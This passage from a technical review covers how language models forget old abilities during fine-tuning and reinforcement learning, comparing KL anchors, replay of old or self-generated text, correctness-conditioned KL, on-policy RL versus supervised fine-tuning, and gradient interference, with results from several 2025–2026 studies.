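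They then checked whether a stronger drift penalty could restore the lost performance while keeping the reward high. On SQuADv2 and DROP, two reading-comprehension tests, they found a value of γ that reversed the declines in score with little loss of reward. Raising β instead reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored either score. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference in place of the SFT model gave similar results, which rules out the simplest explanation for the penalty's failure, that it was preserving damage from the SFT stage.

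However, Ouyang and colleagues changed two things at once. The γ term applies the protection to different text, and it trains on real documents instead of comparing outputs with a frozen copy. A KL penalty computed on pretraining text would separate their effects. Even with the mixture, the final models still trailed GPT-3 on both reading tests and on translation. But training the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took only 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, and labelers liked its answers about as much as those of the model trained without the pretraining text.

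### Anchors on old prompts

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with RL and then on general chat. During the chat stage, it applied the KL penalty only to the old task, using a buffer of 512 prompts from the mathematics training set.

Without an anchor, chat training reduced the average mathematics score of the 0.6-billion-parameter model from 45.9 to 4.1. With a KL(ref ‖ new) penalty on the old prompts as the anchor, the score fell to 35.8. The larger models forgot less even without the anchor. The 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 58.6 to 35.0 without it and to 52.1 with it. The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 69.8 to 56.0 without it and to 62.3 with it.

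The anchor's protection was uneven, which the averages don't show. The table gives the share of forgetting the anchor prevented on each of three tests. The first test uses held-out problems from the dataset that supplied the anchored prompts.

| Model | Held-out problems, same dataset | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60% | 89% | 64% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88% | 81% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 39% | 12% |

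In the two larger models, but not the smallest, protection was strongest on problems like the anchored ones and weakest on olympiad problems. Olympiad problems are less like the anchored prompts, which may explain the difference, but they also need longer chains of correct steps, which may make the ability to solve them easier to lose. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked only the held-out problems would have badly overestimated how much olympiad mathematics the 4-billion-parameter model had kept.

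The direction of the KL penalty also mattered. With KL(new ‖ ref) on those old prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 23.6 in mathematics, compared with 56.0 without an anchor. The researchers had tuned the penalty's strength only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and reused that value at the other sizes, so a poorly chosen strength may explain the failure. KL(ref ‖ new), tuned in the same way, caused no such failure at any of the three sizes.

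### Text that the model generates itself

InstructGPT's mixture and the mathematics buffer both need old data or old prompts. Marek and colleagues show that a language model can generate its own. As the first section explained, prediction loss on text from the frozen model equals KL(ref ‖ new) on average, up to a constant. The two losses still behave differently in a short training run. Suppose the frozen model continues "The sky was" with "blue" 60% of the time, "grey" 30% and "clear" 10%. A generated passage contains only one of these words. If it is "grey", prediction loss raises the probability of "grey" at that step and lowers the other two, whereas the KL loss compares the whole distribution at once. Over many passages the average gradients are the same, but prediction loss gives a noisier estimate from each small batch.

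Marek and colleagues tested this on a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. They fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text for several passes, stopping when held-out loss began to rise. All arms used the same small learning rate, and the replay arms used a strong weight of λ = 10. Plain fine-tuning learned the mathematics well but forgot the web text. The KL arms forgot least, whether the old text was real or generated, and training on old text with the ordinary prediction loss forgot only slightly more.

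They also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning and forgot more web text. Together with Li and Hoiem's result for the uniform weight penalty, this suggests that restricting how the weights can change is a poor substitute for checking what the model does on old text.

Replay is harder with released chat models, because their developers rarely publish the pretraining data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, on about 200,000 examples. To get replay text, they gave the frozen model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. Its output included the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python. As an alternative source of replay text, they used the public pretraining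 data of another model, OLMo 3. They measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

A KL penalty on either kind of text almost eliminated the forgetting, while ordinary prediction loss on the OLMo text made it worse than no replay. According to Marek and colleagues, this is probably because prediction loss trains the model to imitate a corpus it never learned from, which adds a new task. The KL penalty instead trains the model to keep its earlier predictions, whatever the text. A developer who has lost the original data can therefore apply a KL penalty to other documents, but training on them directly may make forgetting worse.

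This protection has a gap. The generated passages looked like pretraining data, although the model was by then a chat assistant, and the three tests mostly measure knowledge. By the argument about location, an anchor on such passages should protect facts about chemistry better than it protects the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. A later section covers the separate literature on anchors for refusals.

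Replay also makes fine-tuning faster because it allows a higher learning rate. Marek and colleagues confirmed that a low learning rate reduces forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same loss on the new text, and below some point, lowering it further no longer helped. With replay in every batch, small models could learn Spanish at a high learning rate and lose little English.

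### When the network has no room left

Even a perfectly placed anchor can't help if the network lacks room for both old and new material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores two to four bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. They pretrained two models of that size mostly on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens), then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on generated text. The model pretrained on fewer tokens improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The overtrained model got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, and changing the penalty's strength only changed how much English it gave up.

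With a weak penalty, every model tested could reach a fixed target in Spanish but forgot a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, small or overtrained models never reached the target in 100 passes over the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. In the mathematics runs, replay made more difference than model size and removed most of the forgetting across the range of models.

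Joint training runs into the same limit. Marek and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to convergence on different mixtures of English and Spanish, and no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. When a network has no spare capacity, both methods end in a compromise, which joint training chooses in advance and anchored training reaches later.

The finding fits *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025), which reports that longer pretraining can make later adaptation harder. It is less certain that the cause is a lack of spare capacity. Larger models reach a given loss with less text, so models compared at equal loss differ in length of training as well as size. Marek and colleagues also found that small models of the same size and pretraining loss forgot less if they had trained at a higher learning rate, which capacity alone wouldn't explain.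 High learning rates tend to lead to flatter minima, where moving the weights a given distance raises the old loss less. An overtrained model might therefore forget more because its old loss is more sensitive to weight changes, as well as because it has little spare capacity.

Most of these runs used models with at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog experiment used a model with more than a billion. However, the ratio of 17,000 tokens per parameter is not unusual, since developers who want small models that are cheap to run have trained them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

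### When the frozen model is usually wrong

So far the cost of an anchor has been that it protects too little. It can also protect things that the developer wants to change. If a program can check whether a response is correct, the penalty splits into three parts, as *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows. Write q for the share of correct responses in the frozen model and z for the share in the new one. Then

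KL(ref ‖ new) = [ q · log(q/z) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − z)) ]
+ q · KL(ref's correct responses ‖ new's correct responses)
+ (1 − q) · KL(ref's wrong responses ‖ new's wrong responses).

The first line penalizes any change in how often the model is right. The second penalizes changes in the mix of correct solutions, such as a shift from algebra to geometry. The third penalizes changes in the mix of mistakes, which hardly anyone wants to preserve.

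Suppose the frozen model solves a problem 10% of the time and the new one solves it 90% of the time, with the same mix of solutions and the same mix of mistakes. The second and third lines are zero. The first is 0.8 · log 9, or about 1.76, so the entire penalty comes from the model's improvement.

The penalty also puts a ceiling on improvement. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and β = 1, the binary-reward formulas from the previous section give these success rates at the optimum:

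| Frozen model's success rate | Best rate under KL(ref ‖ new) | Best rate under KL(new ‖ ref) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 32% | 23% |
| 50% | 71% | 73% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% |

A penalty of this strength does little harm where the frozen model was already good, but it blocks most of the learning where the model was usually wrong. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the first row to 90% and 99.6%. However, the same β applies to every prompt, so lowering it for the hard problems also weakens the protection on the easy ones.

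Correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), the paper's proposed method, keeps only the second line. In theory, the best policy is then always correct and chooses among correct solutions in the same proportions as the frozen model. The researchers checked this in a small simulated task with 200 possible actions, of which 12 were correct in each situation, and a frozen policy that chose correctly about 10% of the time. Among policies that reached about 96% correctness, the one trained with CoKL used more of the correct actions than those trained with the full penalties.

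In the experiment with mathematics followed by chat, CoKL mainly improved chat. The smallest model scored 74.4 on chat with CoKL and 67.6 with the full KL(ref ‖ new), while the other models scored between 1 and 2 points higher with CoKL. The mathematics averages differed by less than a point at every size. This experiment doesn't directly test the ceiling, which concerns a reward and a penalty on the same prompts, because here the reward was on chat and the penalty on mathematics.

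Keeping only the second line looks risky for preservation, because a model that fell from 90% correct to 10% would incur no penalty if its remaining correct solutions kept their old proportions. In practice, the program estimates the new model's mix from eight sampled responses per prompt. If none of the eight is correct, the loss only trains the model to imitate the frozen model's correct solutions, which pushes the success rate back up. This happened on 16% of the sampled groups for the smallest model and 3% for the largest. The researchers also tried explicitly penalizing drops below the old success rate, but this brought no consistent gain in mathematics and lowered the chat scores.

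CoKL needs a program that can check whether an answer is correct, which is a reasonable requirement for mathematics but a difficult one for short stories. All the anchors in this experiment also added computing time. On the smallest model, the first training step took 205 seconds without an anchor and 293 to 323 seconds with one.

### Skills that the frozen model never had

An anchor to the starting model can't preserve what the model learns afterwards, and RL can undo its own progress even on a fixed set of prompts. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how methods like GRPO learn. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every response is right, none scores above the average, so a mastered prompt stops contributing to training. Training on other prompts keeps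 changing the weights, which can erode the skill. If the success rate on a prompt drops to 1%, a group of eight has a 92% chance of containing no correct response, in which case the model gets no signal to relearn it.

To measure forgetting, Shen and colleagues track each prompt's success rate during training. The attained gain is the rise from the starting rate to the best rate so far, and the unrecovered loss is the fall from that best rate to the current one. The net improvement is the gain minus the loss, so a rising average can hide a lot of forgetting.

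They first isolated the effect of data order. They saved the successful responses from RL runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, once in the original order and once shuffled, with everything else identical. In all six combinations of model and task, the original order led to more unrecovered loss. For a Llama model learning to code, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling.

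Shuffling is impossible in a live run because it would need responses the model hasn't generated yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored the model's past successes and added a term to the RL objective to raise their probability. The table gives some of the results. Pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct, and pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 is.

| Task and model | Measure | Before RL | RL, no anchor | RL with replay of successes |
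|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Pass@1 | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 |
| | Pass@64 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | Pass@1 | 32.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| | Pass@64 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Letter-for-digit sums, Qwen2.5-3B | Pass@1 | 0.4 | 31.8 | 58.6 |
| | Pass@64 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 |

They also tried the usual anchor, a KL(new ‖ ref) penalty toward the starting model, with β at 0.001 and 0.01. With both settings, the model learned less on mathematics than with replay and still forgot more. On coding, the stronger setting kept most of the original pass@64, which was above 80% before RL began, but sharply limited the gains. The anchor thus preserved the ability to solve problems the starting model could already solve occasionally, but did poorly with those the model learned to solve later.

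The problem was the penalty's reference, the frozen copy, rather than its location, since the penalty here applied to the training prompts themselves. On a set of logic puzzles, one model went from solving 6.5% to 93.4%. If it later slid back to 50%, it would move closer to the frozen copy, and the first line of the split above would shrink. The anchor therefore pulls the model toward forgetting newly learned skills.

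Replay of successes is a kind of anchor, because its extra term amounts to minimizing KL(past successes ‖ new), with a reference that grows as the model discovers solutions. It also tolerated much larger updates. In a sweep of learning rates on mathematics, unanchored RL collapsed at the two highest rates and the KL penalty didn't reliably prevent the collapse, while the model trained with replay kept improving. Some developers instead replace the frozen copy with a newer one from time to time. That protects recent gains but lets older abilities weaken slightly at each replacement, because no later reference fully retains them.

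### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Like DAPO, some other recipes for reasoning models leave out the penalty. SimpleTIR, a 2025 recipe for reasoning with tools, drops it to encourage exploration, and the "RL, no anchor" results in the table come from a variant of GRPO without it. The ceiling calculation partly supports this choice, since the most valuable training problems are often ones that the starting model usually gets wrong.

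InstructGPT's penalty was meant to stop the policy from exploiting a learned reward model. In mathematics and coding, the reward can now come from a program that compares the final answer with a known solution. Such a program leaves less to exploit, so that reason for the penalty is weaker there than it was for general helpfulness.

In the unanchored runs on mathematics and coding, pass@1 rose but pass@64 fell below its starting value, so the models became more reliable on some problems and lost others that they used to solve occasionally. A developer who ships single answers may accept that loss, but it is a bigger concern for one who plans to continue RL, because RL can reinforce only the solutions that the model still samples. On the letter-for-digit sums, unanchored training had mostly stopped improving within 150 steps, and by then few prompts produced both right and wrong responses.

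Good scores on reasoning tests, including competition mathematics, don't show that a model trained without the penalty has kept its other abilities, such as translating French. The Qwen3 models that lost much of their mathematical ability during chat training also had no anchor. The loss was smaller in the larger models, falling from 42 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 14 at 4 billion, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate to a frontier model.

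### Anchors that fade

An intermediate option is to start with an anchor and then remove it. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ANCHOR*, using simulated robots that learn first from recorded data and then by acting. When the robots switch to acting, the critic, a network that estimates how much reward each action will bring, can badly overrate actions that the recordings don't contain. A policy that follows those estimates may fail at tasks it could do before the switch.

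ANCHOR adds β · KL(new ‖ ref) to the policy's loss, with the policy learned from the recorded data as the reference. It lowers β linearly to zero over 40,000 to 160,000 of the 400,000 steps, depending on the task. Cho and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant β and with no penalty on three tasks. Without the penalty, performance collapsed early on all three. The constant penalty prevented the collapse but limited the final success rate on two of them, where the starting policy was mediocre. The fading penalty did best overall.

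The theoretical bound on the total shortfall from the best policy explains the trade-off. In this bound, the anchored phase contributes its length times the gap between the starting policy and the best one, plus a term for whatever drift the penalty allows. Staying close to the starting policy therefore adds little to the shortfall if that policy is good, but adds a lot at every step if it is bad. Consistent with this, the anchor made a clear difference in the experiments when the starting policy succeeded often and much less when it seldom did. On a task where the starting policy almost never succeeded, the anchored robots failed to learn, as did those trained with the rival methods.

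With ANCHOR, average success across six tasks rose from 46% to 96%, and the worst drop along the way averaged 17 points, compared with 25 to 47 points for five other methods. The comparison somewhat favors ANCHOR, because Cho and colleagues picked its best settings for each task but used published settings for most of the other methods. They also found that mixing the recorded data into later training often prevented the early collapse. The anchor is therefore mainly useful when the old data is no longer available, which is also why Li and Hoiem used one.

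A fading anchor suits these robots because the reward still depends on the skill at risk. A robot that forgets how to open the door stops earning reward, so training corrects it even after the penalty has gone. But a reward for refusing dangerous requests doesn't depend on how well the model writes Python. If the developer let the anchor fade in that case, nothing in the remaining training steps would preserve the model's ability to write Python.

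## Why training on the model's own outputs forgets less

RL may preserve old abilities partly because of how it gets its training data, rather than entirely because of the anchor. RL is on-policy, meaning the model trains on responses it has just generated. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually off-policy, because people or another model wrote the responses. In several experiments, RL with no KL penalty kept old abilities far better than SFT.

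### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL term. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, larger models supplied correct solutions to the same prompts. Six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and code, measured forgetting in the language models. For the robot model, the test of forgetting was an old skill, opening and closing drawers.

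The researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the frontiers. As accuracy on the new task rose, old scores hardly changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT. The losses were steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in old scores. When the researchers repeated the chemistry SFT runs on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the starting scores were better but the trade-off was the same.

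To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task that they could train to convergence. A network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and can output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also been trained earlier to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by its accuracy on those pictures.

Suppose any even digit is a correct answer when the network is shown a 4, and the starting network answers "4" 20% of the time, "0" 10%, other even digits 20% and odd digits 50%. Doubling the probability of every even answer makes the network always correct, with KL(new ‖ ref) = log 2, about 0.69. Always answering "0" is equally correct, but the divergence is log 10, about 2.30. One of the SFT arms used this labeling, with 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. RL rewarded any correct answer,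 so it didn't require the network to move that far from the reference.

When forgetting was plotted against KL(ref ‖ new), measured on the digits, RL and SFT fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% in the language models. On the digit task, KL(new ‖ ref) explained 93%, but changes in the network's internal activations explained only 52–55% and changes in its weights 34–58%. Weight changes scaled by Fisher information from the old task, as in elastic weight consolidation, explained 58%.

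Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the "oracle" labels, which are always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the starting network's answers. In the example, these would be "4" 40% of the time, "0" 20% and other even digits 40%. SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network roughly matched RL. RL's advantage therefore came from the solution it found, which SFT could also reach with the right labels.

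The oracle policy is the old model conditioned on being correct, derived in the second section as a limiting case of the anchored optimum. The paper proves that RL with a pass-or-fail reward also converges to the nearest correct policy, but only under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. Even when the policy is a simple list of probabilities, ordinary gradient steps favor correct answers that are already common. In the example, the odds of "4" over "0" would rise above two to one instead of staying there. So RL tends to find nearby solutions but isn't guaranteed to find the nearest one.

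### The dispute over negative examples

On-policy sampling isn't the only difference between RL and SFT. RL also lowers the probability of wrong responses, whereas SFT only imitates right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences by training on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Source of responses | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from wrong responses |
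|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed data from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples responses from the model and trains only on the correct ones. It behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which compares correct and incorrect responses from other models, behaved like SFT. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the other two with much less drift, so negative examples don't seem to be what protects old abilities.

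Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain the gap differently in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text as input, on seven question-answering datasets in sequence. With SFT, its accuracy by the end had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1% on the science dataset and from 52.1% to 40.1% on MMMU, a general test. With RL, it stayed accurate on the earlier tasks and its MMMU score rose to 54.2%.

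They point to problems the model can't yet solve, having found that the KL penalty wasn't the main reason. If every sampled response fails, RL has nothing to reinforce and barely changes the weights, whereas SFT makes the model imitate an answer far beyond its ability. Shenfeld and colleagues treat this as a claim about negative examples and reject it. However, 1–0 Reinforce also makes no update when every sample is wrong, so the four-way test can't separate the effect of on-policy sampling from that of skipping hard problems.

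In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) had the starting model answer the training questions, then fine-tuned it on its correct responses for two epochs (passes over the data). This method, Self-SFT, skips problems the model can't solve, but that wasn't enough to prevent severe forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 34.6 points on other tests after Self-SFT on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but only 0.3 points after GRPO.

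The Self-SFT result also seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, because correct samples from the starting model are nearly oracle labels. The measured drift may explain the result. Llama's KL(ref ‖ new) was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO, so Self-SFT moved the model far from its starting point even though the starting model had generated the training data. Each prompt had at most five sampled responses, and repeated training on a few fixed examples can make a model assign them much higher probability than the starting model did. When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of every epoch, most of the forgetting disappeared. This takes less compute than generating them at every step, as RL does.

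Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's KL penalty, which made little difference except for Llama models trained on instruction following. They then tried REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that doesn't score each response against its group. Models trained with it learned less than with GRPO but forgot much less than with SFT. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it gained 25.5 points with SFT but lost 36.4 on other tasks, while with GRPO it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on other tasks.

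### When supervised training forgets less

In the experiments, RL preserved old behavior better than SFT, although their objectives might be expected to have the opposite effect. SFT minimizes KL(target ‖ model), while RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model ‖ target), with the anchored optimum as its target. KL(model ‖ target) penalizes a model less for covering only part of the target, which could make it easier for RL to drop old behavior.

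Chen and colleagues examined the puzzle with bell curves on a line. The ideal policy has a large "old" curve centered at −3 and a smaller "new" one at 3.5. They first gave the model a single curve, starting near the old one, and trained it with either SFT or RL until its overlap with the new curve, measured from 0 to 1, had risen by 0.9. SFT lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve and RL lost 0.70. SFT forgot less because it stretched the model's curve across both behaviors, whereas RL moved the curve toward the new one.

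Chen and colleagues then gave the model two curves, one near the old behavior and a spare one at 0.5. RL moved the spare curve to the new behavior and left the other largely in place. SFT took probability from the old curve to cover the new data, and lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old behavior for the same gain on the new one. They argue that real language models resemble this case because these models already produce many kinds of response. But RL also began to forget when the new behavior was further from the spare curve.

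*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves theorems about the two-curve case. Let β be the share of the model's probability on the old behavior. If the two behaviors don't overlap and the model already represents both perfectly, the SFT loss on new data alone is log(1/(1 − β)) plus a constant. This loss is lowest at β = 0, so ideal SFT removes the old behavior. For RL toward a target that gives the old behavior a share α, the best β is α. RL's pull on the old curve's center is also small when the curves are far apart. The bound on this pull contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the centers in standard deviations. The factor is 0.61 at δ = 2 and 0.01 at δ = 6.

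These theorems explain less about sampling than they seem to, because the RL target includes the old behavior by assumption and the SFT data doesn't. Mixing a share λ of old data into SFT moves its best β to λ. The theory also treats all responses as one distribution, but a language model's distribution depends on the prompt, so it can learn to refuse a request for bomb instructions without making Python answers less likely. The target that retains the old behavior corresponds to RL with a KL penalty, but *RL's Razor* used RL without one. The same paper shows that TTT-Discover, another method that trains on the model's own samples, can lose the old behavior completely if its KL anchor is too weak.

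### How drift on new inputs can predict damage elsewhere

The previous section argued that an anchor mainly protects behavior on inputs like those it is computed on, so it is unclear why drift on chemistry questions would predict losses in coding. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation.

Drift on new prompts probably predicts forgetting partly because the model uses the same weights for old and new inputs. In the two-weight example from the second section, the old loss is (10x² + 0.1y²)/2. If outputs on the new prompts are equally sensitive to x and y, moving either weight from 0 to 1 causes the same drift on those prompts, but moving x raises the old loss by 5 and moving y raises it by only 0.05. Drift on new prompts is therefore a good predictor when the runs push the weights in similar directions and differ mainly in how far they move them. This may well be true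 of runs that start from the same model and train on the same task.

The digit and clothing tasks also shared the network's ten outputs, so learning to answer "0" for every even digit could easily push the network toward category 0 for a photograph of a coat. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyzes a similar effect in a linear model that produces one token. Even correct labels can cause forgetting if they teach an arbitrary preference among correct answers, because fitting that preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. RL avoids this in the linear model if the model starts with no preference among the correct answers.

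KL(ref ‖ new) predicts forgetting less well across different tasks and models, where Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in Llama-3.2-1B without any loss on other tests, while Self-SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of only 3.0 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B but a 14-point loss. Divergence varied so much between tasks that a developer can't use one threshold for all of them.

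Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that uses drift on the old task instead. The change in the old task's average reward is at most

B · √(H · KL / 2),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and KL is the average KL(ref ‖ new) per token on the old task. The guarantee is loose. With a reward between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, a drift of 0.0001 per token still allows a fall of 22 percentage points. Drift on the new task can replace drift on the old one only if the two tasks have similar inputs.

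They also trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five visual reasoning tasks in sequence, choosing recent datasets so that the model was less likely to have seen similar material in pretraining. The table compares the model's accuracy right after learning each task with its accuracy at the end of the sequence, both averaged over the five tasks.

| Training | Right after each task | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
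| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO, penalty on the current task | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO, another RL method | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO, their method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

RL without a penalty caused about half as much forgetting as SFT, which is still a lot. The usual KL penalty helped this model, but Luo and colleagues report no consistent benefit across three model sizes. CPO adds a weight anchor to RL, penalizing changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Its success suggests that on-policy sampling and explicit anchors can complement each other. The previous section's Qwen3 results also suggest this, since those models lost much of their mathematical ability during unanchored RL on chat.

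### How much of the gap is learning rate

Lai and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for RL, so their SFT runs may have forgotten more partly because they took larger steps. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested the effect of the source of the training responses separately from that of the learning rate. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. They used responses from either the teacher or the student and kept the other settings fixed.

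At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the student's average on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of which model wrote the responses. When training minimized KL(teacher ‖ student), the student learned the new tasks about as well at the lower rate as at the higher one. In a finer sweep on the arithmetic task, training on the teacher's responses caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's own in nearly every comparison.

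This result is compatible with the oracle experiment in *RL's Razor*. Both arms here were learning to match the same teacher, and the oracle experiment suggests that the policy a model is trained toward matters more than the source of the samples. The result is evidence against the idea that sampling from the current model protects old abilities by itself. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, sampling also influences which of the many correct policies the model learns.

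Piskorz and colleagues did find advantages that benchmark averages would not show. Students trained on their own responses did better on a harder version of the arithmetic puzzle. In another test, the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, and most students began answering in Spanish too, but those that trained on their own responses and minimized KL(student ‖ teacher) mostly kept answering in English. This helps developers who want to preserve a model's habits as well as its test scores.

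Joshi and colleagues, who retuned the tool-use model in the first section, also revisited the worst SFT result for Llama-3.1-8B in *Retaining by Doing*, where the model lost 38.5 points on other tests after training on MMLU. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on MMLU and the model lost essentially nothing on the other tests. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate with Self-SFT, but those models didn't reach the target accuracy even after ten epochs. Joshi and colleagues recommend combining the lower rate with smaller batches, which allow more updates in the same number of epochs.

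Learning rate can't easily explain the whole gap in *RL's Razor*, because its language-model sweeps for RL and SFT covered overlapping ranges with the same minimum, 10⁻⁵. That minimum may still have been too high for SFT. Much of the published gap probably reflects overly aggressive SFT settings, but on-policy training does seem to tolerate poorly chosen settings better.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

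RL needs a reward, and many developers have only examples of good responses. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which trains on-policy from such examples. Suppose the developer has a good refusal of a bomb-making request. The model is given only the request and generates its own response. A second copy is given both the request and the example refusal, and computes probabilities for the next token at each point in the model's response. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. The copy is nearly the same model with the example added to its input, so the responses it favors should be closer to the model's own than an outside author's would be.

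In the paper's sequential experiment, one model learned three skills in turn while keeping the earlier ones and its unrelated abilities. Joshi and colleagues repeated part of this with chemistry followed by tool use. With aggressive settings, SFT reached 64% on tool use, but the model forgot most of the chemistry it had learned. With gentler settings for the tool-use stage, SFT preserved chemistry and general abilities essentially as well as SDFT. SDFT worked across a wider range of settings, but it could also cause severe forgetting when Joshi and colleagues chose settings by new-task accuracy alone.

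The copy's weights are a running average of the model's weights, so the copy changes as the model trains, and nothing pulls either of them back to the original model. *iSDFT* (2026) describes standard SDFT as the choice that favors new learning most, because SDFT treats the copy's distribution as the full target at every step. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds in theory that SDFT and SFT differ little when learning a single task, so the case for SDFT's extra computation depends on how much the model retains of what it had already learned.

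### Consequences for the comparison with joint training

A post-hoc stage can be implicitly anchored even when its loss has no KL term. Most of the later stages in the first section's table were supervised, often with no anchor and on responses the model didn't generate. If such a stage does worse than putting the goal into pretraining, the fine-tuning method and learning rate may be responsible more than the late addition of the goal. A stronger baseline would use gentler settings, such as a lower learning rate, and on-policy data where possible.

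On-policy data should be easy to get for refusals. A chat model already refuses some dangerous requests, and it refuses others if a prompt tells it to. The developer could collect the model's good refusals, train on them and generate new ones each epoch. On-policy data would be much harder to get for the chemistry text and symbolic music that Baek and colleagues added to pretraining, because a model can't sample facts it has never learned. Ordinary SFT on the specialist text is a reasonable baseline there, if the experimenter also tunes it for retention.

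Among these studies, the closest comparison with joint training comes from Lai and colleagues. Their RL model, trained on seven tasks in sequence without replay, performed about as well as models trained on all seven together. SFT on the tasks in sequence averaged 54.0%, compared with 62.9% for SFT on all of them at once. Sequential and joint training both started from a finished model, so the experiment doesn't show how either would compare with including the tasks in pretraining.

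## When objectives trained together get in each other's way

Joint training keeps the old data in the mixture, which helps protect the model's old abilities throughout training. But both objectives affect the same weights at every step, so an update that helps one can hurt the other, which researchers call interference. Unlike forgetting, interference happens while the model is still being trained on both objectives.

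The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose a model has only two weights, and its loss on Python code has the gradient (1, 0) while its loss on refusals has the gradient (−3, 4). Joint training uses the sum, (−2, 4), so a small step of size η changes the weights by (2η, −4η). The refusal loss falls by 22η and the summed loss by 20η, but the Python loss rises by 2η. The same can happen in anchored fine-tuning, where one of the two gradients is the gradient of the drift penalty.

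Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative, as it is in the example (−0.6). A small step down the summed gradient still lowers the summed loss, so they don't regard conflict alone as harmful. They expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the losses curve sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and a step of realistic size helps that gradient's task less, and hurts the other task more, than the gradients alone would indicate.

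### Changing the gradients

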